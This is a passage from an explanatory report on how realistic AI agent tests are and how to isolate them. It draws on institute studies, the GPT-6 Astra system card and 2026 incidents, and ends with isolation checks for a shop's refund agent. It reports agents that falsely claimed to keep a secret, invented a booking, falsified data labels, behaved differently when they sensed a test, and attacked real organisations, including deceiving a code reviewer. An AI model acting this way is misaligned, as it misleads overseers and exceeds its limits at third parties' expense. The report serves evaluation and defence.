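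AISI expects undefended ranges to become so easy that they no longer reveal differences between the strongest models. It plans to add active monitoring, real-time incident response, and software that detects attacks on individual machines. In a later comparison of open and closed models, AISI still lists defenders, defensive tools and penalties for triggering alarms as missing.

### The same tasks in two institutes' environments

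The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea tested whether agents leak data during ordinary work, when nobody is attacking them. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, describes 12 tasks, six written by each institute, including welcoming new employees, booking a flight and answering customers. Each institute built its own environment and ran all 12 tasks in it ten times with each of three unnamed models, for a combined 720 runs.

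Most tools were local copies or mock servers with invented data, though a few, such as the Slack workspace, were real services. The institutes did not filter what the tools returned, so the agents also came across files unrelated to their task. A fourth model simulated the user and scored each run against 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria, which covered correctness and the handling of sensitive data.

The two environments allow a comparison that few studies offer, because the tasks and models are the same and only the stand-in differs. These are the shares of runs that met every correctness criterion or every safety criterion:

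| Tasks written by | Model | Fully correct, Singapore's environment | Fully correct, Korea's environment | Fully safe, Singapore's environment | Fully safe, Korea's environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 38.3% | 41.7% | 51.7% | 56.7% |
| Singapore | B | 58.3% | 35.0% | 100% | 98.3% |
| Singapore | C | 50.0% | 43.3% | 55.0% | 47.5% |
| Korea | A | 71.4% | 70.0% | 46.4% | 40.0% |
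| Korea | B | 74.5% | 66.7% | 60.0% | 52.9% |
| Korea | C | 65.4% | 50.0% | 36.5% | 38.0% |

Changing the environment changed the correctness figures by up to 23 points and the safety figures by at most 7.5. This is slight evidence that safety results carry over between environments better than task success does. But 7.5 points is still more than twice the shop's margin of 3, and the true differences in safety could be larger because each figure comes from only 50 to 60 runs. The two environments also used the same tasks, simulated-user model and judge, so they were probably more like each other than either was like a real workplace.

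Success and safety often diverged. In one task, a pushy customer whose laptop is delayed asks for the supplier's name and prices, which the agent must not disclose. In Singapore's environment, models A and C met every correctness criterion in every run of this task, but none of those runs was fully safe.

In another task, which closely resembles the shop's, a customer asks for a refund, but an internal risk flag means a supervisor has to decide. In one run, the agent noted in its reasoning that it must not reveal the flag, then revealed it to the customer and afterwards reported that it had kept the flag secret. A scorer who read only the agent's reasoning or its final report would have passed this session.

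### Faults in the test itself

Baek and colleagues also checked a tenth of the runs by hand and describe where their own method went wrong.

Agents rarely noticed the simulation, and did so only in the flight-booking task, which had the most complicated interface. After the site rejected a card, one agent decided that it was a demonstration site and looked for a test payment button. Another agent could not open the external booking site, so it made up a reservation, reasoning that the environment was only a test, and began adding the flights to the user's calendar. A fault in the simulation gave this agent a reason to stop doing the task properly. Real websites also break, and the study doesn't show whether the agent would have invented a booking on one of those.

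In about 5% of Singapore's runs, the model playing the user began to act as the assistant. In one run, the agent had just told its employer, Harper, that the meeting was arranged, and the simulated Harper replied, "Hello Harper. I can help with that." Most of these conversations recovered after a few turns. If the same thing happened in 5% of the shop's sessions and the agent never breached policy in them, excluding those sessions would raise the breach rate only from 2.0% to 2.1%.

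It is more serious when the simulated user invents facts. When one agent said that it could not verify a booking, the simulated user made up a confirmation number, and the agent continued on that basis. The institutes made such errors less common by giving the simulated user more information about the task.

**Judging errors.** The judge agreed with human reviewers on 405 of 408 criteria in Singapore's sample and 390 of 408 in Korea's. In Singapore's sample, they agreed on 99.3% of criteria but 91.7% of runs, because one disputed criterion makes the whole run disputed. The shop's claim is about sessions, so the shop should report agreement on sessions.

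Most disagreements between the judge and the human reviewer were about interpretation. In one run, the agent had to summarise a set of software issues without passing on sensitive data, but it read only their titles. The judge marked this as safe, but the human reviewer marked the criterion as not applicable because the agent never opened the issues and so hadn't shown that it could remove sensitive data from them.

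The institutes excluded inapplicable criteria from the safety score and reported how many there were. For model C on Korea's tasks in Korea's environment, 67 of 350 safety criteria were not applicable, and the model met 227 of the other 283, or 80.2%. Counting the 67 as passes would have raised the score to 84.0%. The shop should likewise report how many of its clean sessions ended before the agent had an opportunity to breach policy. If a fault in the simulated tools ended those sessions early, they are not evidence of how the agent behaves when the tools work.

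### What the GPT-6 Astra system card measures

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI asks, in its safety and security chapter, for evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means that the results are a guide to how the model behaves outside the test. A developer can support it by documenting how the test environment differs from the real one. The code doesn't specify how large a difference is acceptable.

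Developers report such differences mainly in system cards, the documents on testing and safety that they publish with a new model. The card for GPT-6 Astra gives measurements of realism in some places and leaves readers to judge it in others.

The most detailed measurement concerns coding. OpenAI ran deployment simulation on 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks, with both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol then judged which run in each pair was real and picked Astra's simulated run 42.6% of the time. By this measure, the simulation was less realistic than in the earlier study, where the figure was 49.5%, though the judge and the tested model were different. A judge would get the same 42.6% by recognising the real run in about 15% of pairs and guessing in the rest.

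In the simulation, Astra received 34 serious flags, for actions such as deleting stored data without permission, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the simulation might still be biased towards Astra in two ways.

One possible explanation for Astra's fewer serious flags is that it recognised more of the tests. Its reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% for the original sessions, which came from several models. OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model had mentioned a test and still found about 57% fewer serious flags for Astra. This check doesn't account for awareness that the models left unstated. OpenAI considers the 42.6% figure more informative about evaluation awareness than these rates, but it comes from GPT-5.6 Sol reading finished transcripts, and Astra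 might notice things that GPT-5.6 Sol misses.

The other concerns the monitor that assigned the flags, which relied on the models' reasoning. OpenAI reports elsewhere in the card that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Some of the reduction in flags could therefore be due to the monitor missing more misbehaviour. This is less of a concern for highly destructive actions, which OpenAI expects a monitor to recognise without the reasoning.

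OpenAI treats the result as a signal about internal use rather than a direct measure of safety in external use, because external users bring different tasks.

Elsewhere, the card describes the realism of its tests without measuring it. OpenAI placed Astra in what it calls realistic workplace applications, including email, messaging and sales software, and found misaligned outcomes in 3.4% of tasks, compared with 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's rate fell to 3.0% when its instructions said when to ask the user for approval. The tasks were deliberately difficult, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, which probably makes the rates too high for ordinary work. Any hazards missing from the applications would have the opposite effect. Readers can use the results to compare the two models, but not to tell whether Astra's rate in a real office would be above or below 3.0%.

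Apollo Research, an outside tester, made the most cautious statement. It had three days to test a nearly final version of Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But across Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing period, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

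That judgement seems right, because a model may recognise many more tests than it mentions, as GPT-5.2 did. Astra's card includes both the low rate and the reason to doubt it, which is more useful as long as nobody quotes the rate alone.

### Tests that reached real systems

All these reports assume that the agent's actions in a test have no effect outside it. In 2026, several organisations found that this assumption had been false for some of their tests.

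AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cyber challenge that the institute ran 122 times with seven models to compare two ranges. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access, which let them download tools as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full ability. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, across 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

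In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceive the person who had to approve it, but that person refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people's vigilance.

Some agents crossed a boundary that AISI had intended but not enforced, though none escaped from its sandbox, the sealed-off machine on which it ran. OpenAI explains that the instructions named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not, but did not say how they could use the internet. In some runs, a configuration error also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without exceeding its limits. AISI says this doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents exceeded their limits even when they had what they needed.

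The runs also affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used accounts and material it had left behind. The 9 runs out of 43 are therefore not independent, so we cannot calculate an ordinary margin of error from them. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other conditions.

Anthropic describes a different failure, in evaluations run with an outside partner. The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. OpenAI tightened the isolation of its most capable models after its agents attacked Hugging Face. *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (Axios, 2026) reports that a second independent tester disclosed further cases from July, so the problem was not limited to one organisation's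 setup.

### When an agent believes that nothing is real

AISI later recreated this kind of situation in a simulation for GPT-6 Astra. In the test, internet access appears to have been left on by accident, and earlier attempts at the task have failed. Other language models simulate every tool response, so nothing the agent does can reach a real system. OpenAI reports in Astra's system card that the agent showed the unwanted behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12.0%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. With the more explicit instructions, the true rate in this simulation could still be as high as about 1.3% at 95% confidence.

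Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in it. AISI notes that the test is much weaker evidence about real situations if Astra attacks only when it has correctly worked out that nothing is real. AISI was still investigating this when the card appeared. Astra also often asked the user for permission and sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies, whereas a real user might have stopped it by refusing.

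But an agent can also be wrong about being in a simulation. AISI points out that in earlier incidents, models from other developers incorrectly stated that parts of the environment were simulated, then exceeded their limits. Anthropic's testers had told Claude that parts of its environment were simulated. An agent that takes more risks when it thinks it is in a simulation is dangerous whenever it is mistaken, so evaluators can't simply dismiss its recklessness in tests as an effect of the test.

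The shop faces a small version of this problem because it plans to include a note saying that the session is a test and no money will move. If someone connects the refund tool to the live payment service by mistake, that note could make the agent more likely to pay out real money.

### Checking isolation before and during a test

The shop should therefore treat isolation as an assumption and test it like the others:

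1. From inside the stand-in, try to reach the live payment service, the email system and the open internet. Every attempt should fail.
2. Give the simulated tools passwords and keys that the live services reject. A wrong address then can't move money.
3. Run ten sessions that include refunds, then check the live payment records and the log of outgoing email. Neither should contain anything from the tests.
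4. During the tests, let software block any connection that isn't on a short list of approved ones, and alert somebody at once.
5. Repeat the first three checks whenever the configuration changes.

The fourth step matters because a boundary that holds at first can fail later. AISI's own unsanctioned runs took place between 25 and 28 July, but its general security monitoring did not flag them until the 28th. AISI then stopped the tests within about an hour. It is now adding tools to monitor evaluations as they run, and it will require testers to justify internet access instead of allowing it by default. It also advises evaluators to assume that a capable model may exceed its limits, and to restrict in advance what the model could do in that case.

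Technical checks can't replace a review of the design. Three weeks before the incident, AISI had published an exercise in which its engineers used advanced models to look for configuration errors in its research platform. Such a search would not have flagged the open internet connection, because AISI had chosen it. The institute says it had accepted the risk with earlier models and did not reconsider it quickly enough as models became more capable. The shop should reconsider its own permissions whenever it changes the underlying model, even if nothing else in the stand-in has changed.

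Isolation also has to stop information from getting in. In April 2026, AISI reported that it had put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, worked out who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. An agent that can learn this much can easily recognise a test. The shop should search everything its agent can read, including file names, error messages and account names, for signs of the testers. A refund tool that runs on a machine called "refund-sim-03" moves no real money, but the agent could infer from the machine's name that it is being tested.
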